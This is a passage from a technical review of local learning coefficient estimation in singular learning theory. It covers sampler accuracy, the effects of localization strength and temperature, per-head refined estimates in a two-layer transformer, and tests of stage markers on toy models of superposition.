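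Hitchcock and Hoogland measured order separately, as the share of all pairs of networks whose estimates were in the same order as their true coefficients. The adaptive samplers again did better in the larger classes. They also ordered the networks well at step sizes too small to give accurate values. This is the most direct evidence that the order of estimates is more reliable than their values. A likely reason is that a chain that moves too slowly underestimates the coefficient of every network, often by a similar proportion.

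The pairs in this test are much easier to order than neighboring checkpoints. Widths in the smallest class range from 50 to 500, and the LLC grows roughly with the square of the width, so the LLCs of two networks can differ by a factor of a hundred. The LLCs of two neighboring checkpoints may differ by 1%. Hitchcock and Hoogland don't report a separate score for pairs with similar LLCs.

Their small networks also show that the bias depends on the degeneracy. Plain SGLD was accurate at the less degenerate solutions but underestimated the most degenerate ones. The adaptive samplers overestimated the less degenerate solutions and were much closer at the others, for reasons Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain. With either kind of sampler, a training run that moved towards more degenerate weights would therefore produce too large a fall in the curve. The direction would be right, but the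 size of the drop would not. (On these small networks SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall, so the case for adaptive samplers rests on the larger ones.)

Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp to Adam because its failures are easier to see. When the step size is too large, RMSProp's loss traces spike and its estimates exceed the theoretical maximum, half the number of weights, by orders of magnitude. The Adam version gets worse gradually, with no obvious sign in the traces.

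They then compared plain SGLD with the RMSProp version on a four-layer attention-only transformer trained on text for 75,000 steps. They estimated the coefficient of one third-layer head, varying only that head's weights, at checkpoints throughout the run and at sampler step sizes of 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003. The RMSProp curves agreed over a wider range of step sizes, and the loss traces had fewer spikes. When the step was too large, the RMSProp version returned invalid numbers. Plain SGLD gave curves that changed with the step size, and it could return a plausible but inaccurate value without any warning.

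This comparison comes closest to testing the shape of a curve, though it covers only one head and the correct curve is unknown. Repeating part of a checkpoint series at a second step size is worthwhile, especially with plain SGLD, because if the curves disagree, at least one is wrong. Curves that agree, even at several step sizes, could still share an error from γ or the temperature.

Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. At each of their solutions, the LLC is exactly half the number of independent constraints the solution must satisfy. In other models this value is only an upper limit, because the loss can be quartic or flatter in some directions. Good results on deep linear networks are therefore only weak evidence that a sampler handles such directions well.

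### Modular addition and compression

A second family of networks with a theoretical answer comes from Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. Their networks learn to add two numbers modulo a prime p. They have one hidden layer of K units, each of which squares its input. For the fully trained network, the theory gives an LLC of

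½ · K · (3p − 1)

provided that K is not too large and the solution has no special structure. Cullen and colleagues plotted the final estimates against p and against K and found a straight line in both cases, as the formula predicts.

However, the network has 3pK weights, and half that number, ½ · K · 3p, is almost the same as the formula. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula gives 80,896 and half the number of weights is 81,408. Any quantity proportional to the number of weights would produce the same straight lines. The result shows that the estimates put networks of different sizes in the right order. Testing the values would require comparing the slopes of the lines with the formula, and allowing for trained networks that use fewer than K distinct units, which lowers the predicted coefficient.

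The same theory is little help in checking how the estimates change over training. At these sizes, it gives an LLC between about 2,800 and 27,100 for the early phase, when the network memorizes its examples, and 80,896 for the final network. The estimated curve instead falls from a peak as the network starts to generalize. The early figure is for a network with a frozen hidden layer and counts only the output weights, while an estimate for the whole network varies both layers. Because the two formulas cover different sets of weights, comparing their values cannot confirm the size or direction of the fall.

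Large language models have no known theoretical LLC to check estimates against, so researchers compare the estimates with a related quantity that they can measure in another way. Urdshals and colleagues used compressibility. A more degenerate solution should tolerate cruder storage of its weights, because small changes to them affect the loss less. On the Pythia models, they compared LLC estimates with how far they could compress the weights by methods such as quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. The two were closely correlated, in some cases linearly. Such a correlation supports the order of the estimates but not their scale, because multiplying every estimate by three would leave the correlation unchanged.

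For ResNet18, an image classifier, Lau and colleagues compared only runs that differed in one respect, such as the learning rate. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger momentum were all associated with lower estimates and higher test accuracy. This pattern would be expected if these choices favor simpler solutions, but the true order of the learning coefficients is unknown, so the comparison can't confirm that the estimates rank the runs correctly.

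### How γ and the temperature change the estimate

Cullen and colleagues found that the final estimate for one model with fixed weights varied log-linearly with the localization strength γ. Estimates from different papers are therefore not comparable unless they use the same settings.

Each quadratic direction with curvature h contributes ½ · nβh / (nβh + γ) to the estimate, which suggests how such a pattern could arise. For example, suppose nβ = 100 and there are six directions, with curvatures of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The true LLC is 3.

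| γ | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 |
| 10 | 2.24 |
| 100 | 1.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 |

Each tenfold increase in γ hides about one more direction and lowers the estimate by about 0.5. Trained networks often have curvatures spread over many orders of magnitude, so the estimate doesn't settle at any particular value of γ. On a quadratic surface, the estimate depends only on the ratio of nβ to γ, so multiplying nβ by ten has the same effect as dividing γ by ten.

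A strong pull (a large γ) can reverse the order of two checkpoints' estimates. If checkpoint A has ten directions with a curvature of 0.1, and checkpoint B has six with a curvature of 100, the true coefficients are 5 and 3. At nβ = 21.7, the estimates are 4.8 and 3.0 with γ = 0.1, but 0.1 and 2.9 with γ = 100. The order of the estimates is reliable only if the checkpoints have a similar spread of curvatures, or if γ is small enough for the weakly curved directions to contribute.

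When the loss surface is not quadratic, the estimate also depends on the temperature, which determines how far the loss rises among the sampled weights. Consider a single weight with the loss 0.01w² + w⁴. The quadratic term dominates very close to zero, so the exact coefficient is 1/2, but the quartic term dominates further out. Without any pull from γ, the expected estimate is 0.44 at nβ = 72,400 but only 0.26 at nβ = 21.7. At the lower nβ, the quadratic term has almost no effect on the estimate, which is close to the 1/4 expected for a purely quartic loss.

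Zhongtian Chen and Daniel Murfet developed this idea for sequence data in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025). They split the distribution of sequences into modes, which are patterns ranked by strength, and argue that an LLC estimate is insensitive to modes below a threshold. In their account, the estimate then describes the loss surface for a distribution that contains only the stronger modes, and raising the inverse temperature nβ makes the estimate sensitive to weaker ones.

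The settings of a validation test matter as much as its result. Hitchcock and Hoogland ran their benchmark at nβ of about 72,400 and γ = 1, where a direction contributes half its full amount at a curvature of 0.000014. Hoogland and colleagues estimated their language-model curve at nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100, where that curvature is 4.6, more than 300,000 times higher. The benchmark's good agreement shows that the sampler can recover the exact coefficient when the settings allow it. It does not establish that the language-model estimates are accurate, because they describe the loss surface at a much coarser resolution.

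### Checkpoints that are not minima

The main theoretical objection is that the LLC is defined at a local minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is usually not one. Such a checkpoint has no true LLC for the estimate to match, unless one changes the loss function or the point.

The theory has gaps even at a minimum of the loss. It assumes a small ball around the weights with a hard edge, whereas the sampler uses a pull toward the weights, with strength γ. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the two give the same coefficient under suitable conditions on γ, but they have not proved this or found the conditions. The sampler is not guaranteed to converge either. Proofs that SGLD converges generally assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks with more than one layer violate this assumption, because their loss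 is a polynomial whose degree is twice the number of layers. They consider it an open problem why sampling still works locally, and in particular what determines the region that a chain effectively explores.

Furman and Lau avoided the difficulty by changing the loss. They trained deep linear networks with five inputs and five outputs on a target of rank 5, starting from small random weights so that the networks learned one rank at a time. At each checkpoint they replaced the training targets with the network's own current outputs. This makes the loss zero at every checkpoint, so each checkpoint is a global minimum of its new loss. The estimated LLC rose in a step each time the network learned a new rank and the training loss dropped.

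The exact coefficient would not have shown those steps. Random initial matrices have full rank, and training rarely makes them exactly deficient. As long as the hidden layers have at least five units, small changes to one matrix can alter all 25 entries of the product independently, so the LLC is 12.5 at every checkpoint. At an early checkpoint, the directions that belong to unlearned ranks do affect the loss, but too weakly for the sampler to detect. Furman and Lau used chains of only 100 steps with a step size of 0.000001, so a weight moves by only about 0.01 in a direction with no curvature. The estimate rose as the curvature in these directions became large enough for the sampler to detect.

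In this case the early estimates were wrong and the exact curve was flat, yet the estimated curve marked real changes in the network. An LLC estimate can therefore be inaccurate and still help locate stage boundaries. It may mark stages well if it measures the loss surface at the right resolution, even if that resolution is far from the limit in the LLC's definition.

Chen and Murfet similarly defend estimates from checkpoints in ordinary training. Weights that are not a minimum for the full data distribution may still be close to one for the simplified distribution that the sampler resolves. If so, the estimate is a meaningful coefficient for the patterns the network has learned so far. Practical evidence also supports the estimates, since the curves of Hoogland and colleagues were stable under a strong pull and the estimates for the six-input network jumped where its known solutions changed.

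Such stability is weaker evidence than it appears, though, because the pull shrinks the geometric signal along with the error. When γ is very large, both the error from a slope g, −(nβ)² · g²/γ, and the surface's own contribution, nβ/(2γ) times the sum of its curvatures, are proportional to 1/γ. Dividing one by the other gives the relative size of the error:

2 · nβ · g² / (sum of the curvatures)

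This ratio does not contain γ, so once the pull dominates, increasing γ further makes the curve smaller and steadier but no more accurate. Lowering nβ reduces the relative error but also lowers the resolution. At nβ = 21.7, a slope of 1 cancels the contribution of curvatures that add up to 43.4.

Furman and Lau's change of targets suggests a check that does not depend on γ. For a language model, one would replace the actual next token with the checkpoint's own predicted probabilities, which makes the slope of the loss zero at every checkpoint. The resulting coefficient measures how much the weights can vary without changing the model's predictions, not degeneracy in the training loss, so its curve may differ in height from the ordinary one. If a turn appears in both curves, the slope of the training loss cannot be its only cause. If it appears only in the ordinary curve, either the slope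 produced it or it concerns the fit to the data rather than the function the model computes.

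## Measuring single components and chosen kinds of data

A flat stretch in the whole-network curve can mean that nothing is changing or that changes in different parts of the network cancel out. If the estimates for six attention heads each rise by 2 while those for four others each fall by 3, their total stays the same. A change in one head can also be too small to notice in the whole-network curve. A rise of 5 is large for a head whose estimate is 30, but it is about 3% of a whole-network estimate of 150, and random error in the sampler can produce a shift of about that size.

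Averaging over the training data also hides changes. If program code makes up only a few percent of the training text, the average loss hardly changes when a network learns to close brackets in code.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, defined two narrower versions of the LLC that can detect such changes. The weight-refined LLC varies one component's weights and holds the rest fixed. The data-refined LLC uses the loss on a chosen kind of data instead of the training data. One can also combine the two, for example to measure a single head on code.

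### Restricting the sampler

Let v stand for the weights of the chosen component and u for all the others, so that the checkpoint is (u\*, v\*). Let L′ be the loss on the chosen data. The combined coefficient is the rate at which the volume of settings v near v\* that satisfy

L′(u\*, v) − L′(u\*, v\*) < ε

shrinks as ε goes to zero. If v covers the whole network, this is the data-refined LLC, and if L′ is the ordinary loss, it is the weight-refined LLC.

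The estimator changes in the same two places. Wang and colleagues project each SGLD step onto the component's weights, which means setting the step to zero for every other weight, and take both gradients and losses from the chosen data. In the notation used for the ordinary sampler, the update becomes

Δv = −(η/2) · [nβ · ∇_v L′_m(u\*, v) + γ · (v − v\*)] + N(0, η)

Δu = 0

and the estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · [average of L′_n(u\*, v) over the samples − L′_n(u\*, v\*)]

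The projection has to be applied to the injected noise as well as the gradient. If the code blocks only the gradients, the weights outside the chosen component will drift at random, and the estimate will include the effect of that drift on the loss. As with the ordinary estimator, the checkpoint's own loss has to be computed on the same data as the sampled losses. Many libraries store all of a layer's heads in one array, so isolating one head requires a mask that selects its slice.

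For their head curves, Wang and colleagues used a step size of 0.001, nβ = 30, γ = 200 and four chains of 200 steps, with no burn-in. On a quadratic loss, skipping the burn-in lowers the estimate by at most about 2.5% at these settings. Each head takes 800 sampling steps per checkpoint, so sixteen heads take 12,800. Measuring all sixteen at four checkpoints takes about as many steps as the 50,000-step training run.

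The theory's main assumption is that the checkpoint is at a local minimum of the loss. Restricting the weights does not make this harder to satisfy, because a local minimum over all the weights is also a local minimum over one head's weights. Changing the data can break the assumption, because there is no reason to expect a network trained on general text to be at a minimum of the loss on code, even at the end of training. At the settings above, a slope of size g in the loss adds an error of about −4.5g² to the estimate, and this error can differ between heads and datasets.

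### Sixteen attention heads

Wang and colleagues applied these measures to the two-layer language model of Hoogland and colleagues. The model has attention layers without the usual feed-forward layers, and each layer has eight heads. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so 0:3 means head 3 in the first layer and 1:3 means head 3 in the second. Hoogland and colleagues had already divided the training run into five stages, in which the network learned pairs of adjacent tokens, learned longer sequences, developed previous-token heads, developed induction heads, and finally converged.

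Testing whether the curves are informative about the heads requires a classification that does not depend on the LLC. The team first used attention patterns to identify the previous-token, current-token and induction heads, then classed all the others as multigram heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, possibly with gaps, such as "prevent … from".

They then used mean ablation to check what each head contributes to, replacing its output with its average over the dataset. From 100,000 training samples, they collected the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. A program tested whether each token completed a repeated sequence, then whether it closed a bracket or similar pair, then whether it fitted a listed pattern with gaps, and finally whether it belonged to a recurring contiguous sequence. They labeled each head by its most common match and also inspected the examples by hand.

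| Type | Heads | Behavior at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | Attend to the token just before the current one |
| Current-token | 0:5 | Attends almost entirely to the current token; its role is unclear |
| Multigram, first layer | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 0:7 | Predict common sequences; 0:7 also helps to match brackets |
| Multigram, second layer | 1:0 to 1:5 | Predict common sequences; 1:3 and 1:5 mainly complete pairs such as brackets or "neither … nor" |
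| Induction | 1:6, 1:7 | Continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text |

The evidence supports some labels better than others. The program matched 98% of the tokens for head 1:5 to bracket patterns, but only 43% for 1:3 and 23% for 0:7. It also tested for contiguous sequences last and used a loose criterion, counting any sequence that appeared twice among the tokens.

The heads' curves look alike at the start of training and separate later. To group them without the labels, the team used K-means clustering, which treats a curve with estimates at T checkpoints as a point with T coordinates. The algorithm places a chosen number of centers, assigns each curve to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its curves, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The team joined each head's curve on ordinary text to its curve on code, so the groups reflect both.

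With three clusters in the first layer, the algorithm put the two previous-token heads, the current-token head and the five multigram heads in separate clusters. With two clusters in the second layer, it separated the induction heads from the rest. There are 168 ways to divide eight heads into groups of five, two and one, and 28 ways to pick two heads from eight, so this agreement is unlikely to be luck. With four clusters in the second layer, the bracket heads 1:3 and 1:5 formed their own cluster. The remaining four heads split into two pairs, and the ablations gave no obvious reason for this split.

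The choice of method weakens this result somewhat. Wang and colleagues picked the number of clusters by eye, because the standard quality scores work poorly with only eight curves. They also tried three other algorithms. Two of these, when set to find three clusters in the first layer, split the multigram heads into two groups and grouped the current-token head with the previous-token heads. One of those two, when set to find two clusters in the second layer, grouped the bracket heads with the induction heads. Wang and colleagues recommend a majority vote among the algorithms, with extra weight for one that compares the shapes of curves regardless of their height.

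### Final values and memorized sequences

Among the second-layer heads, those that follow a general rule, such as continuing a repeated sequence or closing a bracket, tend to have lower final weight-refined estimates than those that memorize many sequences. The team counted each multigram head's distinct multigrams and compared the counts with these estimates. A straight line accounted for 78% of the variation in the first layer and 81% in the second. In Filan's interview *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland described similar correlations in networks trained on arithmetic and on parity tasks of different sizes.

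The correlations are based on only five multigram heads in the first layer and six in the second. Each head's count covers only the 1,000 tokens most affected by its removal, so it measures how varied those tokens are, not the total number of sequences the head has memorized. A head that strongly affects a few frequent sequences could get a low count even if it had memorized many rare ones. The result supports using the final values to rank heads by how much they memorize, but not converting an estimate into a number of sequences.

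### Repeating the experiment with other seeds

The team trained three more networks that differed only in their random seed. Two of the four runs developed two induction heads and two previous-token heads, and the other two developed one of each. Every run had one current-token head. The team then assigned the new curves to the shape-based clusters from the original run to see whether the groups carried over. The table shows the result with two clusters per layer.

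| Extra run | Induction heads | Heads set apart in the second layer | Previous- and current-token heads | Heads set apart in the first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2 | 1:0 | 1:0 | 0:1, 0:6 | 0:1, 0:6 |
| Seed 3 | 1:6 | 1:6 | 0:2, 0:4 | 0:0, 0:1, 0:3 |
| Seed 4 | 1:1, 1:3 | 1:1, 1:3 | 0:0, 0:3, 0:6 | 0:0, 0:3, 0:6 |

The curves picked out the induction heads in all three networks. In the first layer, they separated heads of the expected type for seeds 2 and 4, but none of the three heads they separated for seed 3 was of that type. Someone with a new network of the same design could therefore use the method to find likely induction heads, but would still need to check the first-layer groups by ablation.

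These runs also include a change that the whole-network curve does not always show. The whole-network estimate falls during the third stage of the original run, but in some other runs it never falls, so a search for plateaus would not find that stage. In every run, the estimates for the multigram heads still begin to decrease after the second stage.

### Measuring the heads on code

Wang and colleagues estimated the whole network's local learning coefficient on children's stories, encyclopedia text, scientific abstracts, several human languages and several programming languages. Except for code, changing the data moved the curve up or down but had little effect on its shape.

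Some stage boundaries shifted. On some datasets, the third-stage fall ran from step 5,500 to 8,000 instead of 6,500 to 8,500. On others, including the children's stories, it flattened out. The team attributes these changes to a small increase in nβ since the earlier study, not to the data. They had also doubled γ from 100 to 200, which makes the sampler less sensitive to weakly curved directions. The new settings could explain a shift common to all the datasets, but they don't by themselves explain why the fall flattened on only some of them. Boundaries estimated with different settings can differ by a thousand steps even when the networks are identical.

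The main theorem of Chen and Murfet's *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* suggests that changing the data affects the estimate by strengthening or weakening individual patterns. A head that handles one kind of pattern should then respond to some datasets more than others.

Wang and colleagues tested this with code from GitHub. Code often repeats variable names and syntax, so they expected induction heads to have higher estimates on code than on general text. They expected lower estimates on code for heads that had memorized phrases rare in code. The second-layer curves matched both expectations.

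The two induction heads also differed from each other. Their final estimates were almost identical on general text, but on code the estimate for 1:6 was clearly higher than that for 1:7. The team therefore predicted that 1:6 had specialized in patterns common in code. They looked at the tokens whose loss rose most when they ablated each head. For 1:6 these tended to involve punctuation and special characters, while those for 1:7 looked more like ordinary prose. This supports the prediction, but it relies on the team's judgment of selected examples. Comparing how much the loss on code rises when each head is ablated would be a more direct test.

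The code curves also date the two heads separately, with the curve for 1:7 peaking several thousand steps before the curve for 1:6. To check this, the team ablated each head and tracked the in-context learning score, which is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th. The score falls when the network learns to use earlier text to predict later text. With 1:7 ablated, the score fell at about the time the curve for 1:6 peaked, and with 1:6 ablated, it fell when the curve for 1:7 peaked. When the sampler varied both heads together, the peak coincided with the end of the fall in the intact network's score. This is the best evidence that a turn in a component's curve can date a change in behavior, because the ablation test does not use the LLC.

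The same comparison also worked on a larger model, Pythia-70m, which has about 70 million weights. Wang and colleagues measured its heads on general text and on code. In one layer, the estimates for a single head differed between the two kinds of data in a way that set it apart, and attention scores confirmed that it was the model's only previous-token head. In the next layer, the heads formed two groups, and those with relatively higher estimates on code were the induction heads, with one exception. The team used these curves to identify heads, not to derive stage boundaries. Later in 2025, Hitchcock and Hoogland published curves for one head of a four-layer transformer, which they used to test the stability of the sampler. Evidence that component curves can locate stages therefore still comes mainly from the two-layer design.

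### Using a smaller model as the source of data

The other data refinement replaces the correct answers instead of the text. Wang and colleagues trained a transformer with only one attention layer and used its predictions as the target for the two-layer network. If M(x) is the one-layer model's probability distribution over the next token after a text x, and f_w(x) is the two-layer network's, the loss is

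L(w; M) = average over texts of KL(M(x) ‖ f_w(x))

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they differ. Drawing next tokens at random from M and using the ordinary loss would give the same estimate on average, but with more noise.

A one-layer model can learn simple multigrams but cannot form induction heads, which depend on a head in an earlier layer. Estimates with this loss should therefore reflect a head's contribution to simple predictions and leave out much of what else it has learned. Early in training, the curves from these estimates were close to the heads' ordinary curves. They began to diverge around the third stage, when the two-layer network started to behave differently from the one-layer model.

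The estimates on the one-layer model's predictions began to fall for the first-layer multigram heads while they were still rising for the second-layer ones. The previous-token, current-token and induction heads had among the largest relative drops. Their drops were easy to explain because these heads had helped to predict simple multigrams at step 8,500 and later took on other roles. The drop in the first-layer multigram heads was unexpected because ablation showed that they kept predicting multigrams throughout training.

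The team proposed that these heads were dropping some simple sequences and instead passing information to the second layer, which could then predict more complicated ones. They call this interaction between the two layers the multigram circuit. The falling curves could also have another explanation. As the two-layer network improves, its predictions move away from the one-layer model's, so its weights are less likely to be near a minimum of this loss. The resulting slope would lower the estimates just when the curves diverge. The curves alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the case for the circuit depends on other tests.

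One test was for sequences whose prediction had moved from a head in one layer to a head in another. At step 8,500, head 0:0 helped to predict phrases such as "years ago". By the end of training, head 1:0 did this instead, and 0:0 only completed words such as "Santiago". Head 0:7 at first predicted the endings of words such as "Fitzgerald", but later handled brackets. Head 1:1 replaced 0:7 in comparisons with "more … than".

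The team tested head 1:5, which closes brackets, more directly. They ablated the first-layer multigram heads, recorded the resulting output of 1:5, and inserted it into a normal run in place of 1:5's usual output, a method known as path patching. Any rise in loss must then come from information that 1:5 did not receive. On sentences with quotation marks nested inside parentheses, patching raised the loss from about the point in training that the team had predicted. On sentences with simple parentheses, it had some effect during the fourth stage but little by the end of training. Head 1:5 therefore seems to depend on the first layer mainly for nested brackets.

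K-composition scores, which are computed from the weights, provide further support. The score measures how strongly a later head's attention reads from the directions that an earlier head writes to. If W is the matrix through which the earlier head writes and M is the later head's query-key matrix, the score is the size of M·W divided by the product of the sizes of M and W. Scores between the multigram heads of the two layers fell in the second stage. They began to rise together in the fourth stage, when scores between the multigram heads and the induction heads began to fall.

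Hoogland told Filan that the team still did not fully understand the network, and that a signal like the falling curve can start an investigation. Here the team used the curve to choose which heads and which period to examine, then tested the idea with ablations and weight measurements.

### Why the parts do not add up to the whole

The heads' estimates can't generally be treated as shares of the network's total. They would be shares if the loss were a sum of separate functions, one for each head. They would also be shares at a bowl-shaped minimum, even if the heads interact, because the coefficient there is half the number of weights, as *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) also notes, and the minimum is still bowl-shaped when only one component's weights vary. Trained networks rarely have such minima.

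In the table, a and b are weights from two different components, and the checkpoint is at a = b = 0.

| Loss | LLC varying a | LLC varying b | Sum | LLC varying both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| a² + ab + b² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| (a + b)² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| a²b² | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

In the third row, a change in one weight can make up for a change in the other, as could happen when two heads write the same information. Freezing either weight prevents this, so the components look less degenerate when measured separately than they are together. The last row resembles two weights in series, where the signal passes through both. While one is zero, changing the other has no effect, so each component measured alone has a coefficient of zero.

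Wang and colleagues cite a theorem that splits the loss near a minimum into a quadratic part and a remainder. The two parts depend on separate variables, so their learning coefficients add. But separating the variables requires a change of coordinates, and the new coordinates generally mix weights from different heads.

The sampler's finite temperature is another reason the estimates don't add up. In the published plots, the final values for the sixteen heads lie roughly between 20 and 50, so their sum is probably above 300. The whole-network estimate stays below 200, even though it also covers the embedding weights, which belong to no head. Dividing a head's estimate by nβ = 30 gives the increase in loss from varying that head alone, which is about 0.7 to 1.7. Sixteen such increases would total more than 10, but a network that gave all 5,000 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability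 would have a loss of only 8.5. Once noise in one head has ruined a prediction, noise in the others can't raise the loss much further.

It is therefore unsafe to subtract the heads' estimates from the whole-network estimate to find what the rest of the network contributes, or to calculate a head's percentage share of a change in the whole-network curve.

### Finding boundaries for each component

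Hoogland and colleagues place a stage boundary wherever the slope of the LLC curve against the logarithm of training time is about zero, which includes peaks. One can apply this plateau rule to each head's curve, using the same checkpoints and sampler settings and smoothing every curve in the same way, and then compare the resulting boundaries with those of the whole network. For the two-layer model, the whole-network boundaries are at about steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000.

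Wang and colleagues carried out only part of this procedure. They plotted the head curves against the whole-network stages, noted that the curves for heads of the same type turn at similar times, and dated the peaks of the two induction heads' curves on code. They did not report a systematic search for plateaus in all sixteen curves or an estimate of how many would appear by chance. Those steps extend their method, and the experiments described here do not validate them.

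Chance plateaus become a serious problem with so many curves. Suppose random error creates a false plateau in 5% of curves. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false plateau among sixteen heads is 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. Measuring the heads on code as well doubles the number of curves and raises the probability to 81%. Keeping the overall risk for sixteen curves at 5% would require a plateau rule with a false-positive rate of only about 0.3% per curve.

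Agreement with a whole-network boundary can also arise by chance. If a plateau counts as a match when its step is within 10% of one of the four boundaries, the matching windows cover about 13% of the range from step 100 to step 50,000 on a logarithmic scale. If each of the sixteen heads had one plateau at a random point on that scale, about two would match.

To estimate how often the rule finds a false plateau on a particular head, one can fit a smooth curve without plateaus to the head's estimates, add random errors of the size seen between sampler seeds, and count how often the rule finds a plateau over many repetitions. A real plateau should also reappear when one repeats the estimates with a new seed. Each head should have the same seed at every checkpoint, which keeps its curve smooth, but different heads should have different seeds. If they share one, the same batches of data can bend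 every curve at the same step, and the agreement between heads will look like evidence of a real plateau.

A genuine plateau in one head that does not appear in the whole-network curve may mark a local change, like the decline of the multigram heads in the runs without a third stage. A whole-network boundary with no plateau in any head is harder to interpret. The change may lie in the embedding weights, or the estimates for some heads may be rising while others fall, in which case the boundary does not mark a pause in the network.

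A head's estimated LLC can also start rising or falling when its own weights have hardly moved. The sampler holds the rest of the network fixed, but the rest of the network differs between checkpoints. For example, when induction heads begin to use the output of a previous-token head, perturbing that head's weights raises the loss more, and this alone can raise its estimate. A component-level boundary therefore marks when the loss began to depend differently on the component. Measuring how far the component's weights moved between the checkpoints before and after the boundary helps to show whether the component itself changed.

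Analysts have so far matched such dates to events they already knew about. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened. For a new component, the date is best used to choose which checkpoints to examine with an ablation or a behavioral test, as the team did for the two induction heads.

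## Whether the markers follow structural change in other systems

Hoogland and colleagues developed the plateau rule on two small transformers and divided the training of each into five stages. The rule could fit those runs and still fail on others, so it needs testing on different systems. Such a test requires dating the structural change without using the LLC. A boundary close to a dated change is a hit, a dated change with no boundary near it is a miss, and a boundary with no change near it is a false alarm.

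False alarms matter as much as hits to someone choosing checkpoints. Suppose a network goes through ten changes and the LLC marks eight of them. If there are also two false alarms, 80% of the markers point to a real change, but with 24 false alarms only 25% do. Counting false alarms requires examining stretches of training in which the structure stays the same, or runs in which the change never happens.

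### The toy model of superposition

The network with six inputs and two hidden units, which produced the opposing staircases, is a version of the toy model of superposition. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. For an input x, the network returns

ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where W is a matrix with two rows and six columns, b holds one bias per input, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Chen and colleagues fed it inputs with one active entry at a time. Each column of W is a point in the plane, so a plot of the six columns shows how the network stores its features. The team also derived the loss exactly and catalogued 18 families of configurations at which its gradient is zero. A run that settles near one of these shows a recognizable shape in its weights and a plateau at a known loss, so the changes can be dated without the LLC.

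In one set of experiments, the team trained on 1,000 examples for 4,500 passes, starting each run close to a square. They chose this start because the run then passes through high-loss configurations early, which makes transitions easier to see. In another set, they started 400 runs from samples of the Bayesian posterior for 100 examples and trained for 5,000 passes. They estimated the LLC during training with γ = 1 and chains of 500 steps.

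The runs made eight kinds of transition between configurations, mostly from one variant of the square to another and then to the pentagon. The estimated LLC rose in all eight. These are the clearest matches between LLC changes and structural changes in any of the systems considered here, because the structural changes are visible in the weights.

One of the eight leaves the polygon unchanged. In the ordinary pentagon, the sixth input is unused, so its bias can take any negative value and its column can be any sufficiently short vector. In the variant that follows, the bias has settled at 1/12 and the column at zero. Fixing these three parameters raises the exact LLC, but the polygon still has five corners. An analyst who dated changes by counting corners would record a false alarm here, so the number of false alarms depends on how finely the analyst describes the structure.

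The heights of the estimates are less reliable than their order. The estimates were negative at the most degenerate configurations, though Chen and colleagues report that more degenerate configurations still got lower values. Part of each rise also comes from the fall in loss. With 1,000 examples, the standard inverse temperature nβ is 1,000/log 1,000, or about 145. The loss falls by 0.0069 when the pentagon changes into its variant. If the average sampled loss stayed the same, that fall alone would raise the estimate by 1.0, or by 0.5 if the code halves the squared error as the likelihood does. The exact rise is 1.5. The loss has steps in the same places, so the LLC curve in this model adds information about degeneracy but doesn't reveal any new stage boundaries.

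In posterior samples from ten datasets of each size, the hexagon took over from the pentagon at between 600 and 700 examples, close to the 600 or so that the free energy formula predicts. No pentagon was seen to turn into a hexagon during training, however. "Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition" suggests that this may happen, but with a low probability at each step. For the eight transitions that did occur in training, the paper's analysis indicates a matching Bayesian transition in six cases and is inconclusive in the other two.

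### Toy models from many seeds

Chen and colleagues chose starting points that favor visible transitions, so their runs do not show how often ordinary training proceeds in distinct steps. In informal results posted online by May 2026, an experimenter trained the same kind of network from 20 random seeds with identical settings. The experimenter looked for a jump from about 1.81 to 2.00 in the effective rank of W, which measures how evenly the matrix uses its two dimensions. Only about a quarter of the runs had a plateau followed by a clean jump, and about one in five stayed stuck in a poorer solution.

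In the clean runs, the LLC estimate at the midpoint of the jump was higher than at randomly chosen points of the same run. This is weak support for the marker, because it rests on about five runs and the jump comes late in training. If the LLC rises over a run for any reason, a late point will exceed most random points even if nothing special happens there. A fairer test would compare the midpoint estimate with those just before and after the jump. A raised value also isn't enough to tell whether the plateau rule would have placed a boundary there, because it could be part of a peak or a steady climb.

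In the same experiments, the LLC estimates may have missed an earlier change. The network's features emerged around step 700, well before the rank jump, but the measurable LLC effect came with the rank jump. Someone using the LLC to find the first checkpoint where a probe or sparse autoencoder could detect those features would have chosen one that was too late.

The experimenter's main criticism is that the size of the LLC's drift over training does not track the formation of circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a computation together. At a sparsity of 0.3, where sparsity is the probability that an input is zero, the network stores two features, one for each dimension, and never enters superposition. Yet the LLC estimate drifted about three times as far as it did at a sparsity of 0.7, where the network stores more features than it has dimensions.

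That is a good reason not to treat a large overall change in the LLC as evidence of a transition. It does not test the plateau rule, which uses the slope of the curve and ignores its total rise or fall. If the curve climbs a long way without levelling off, the rule finds no boundary, which would be correct for a run without a transition. The network at a sparsity of 0.3 does still change during training, going from random weights to two stored features.

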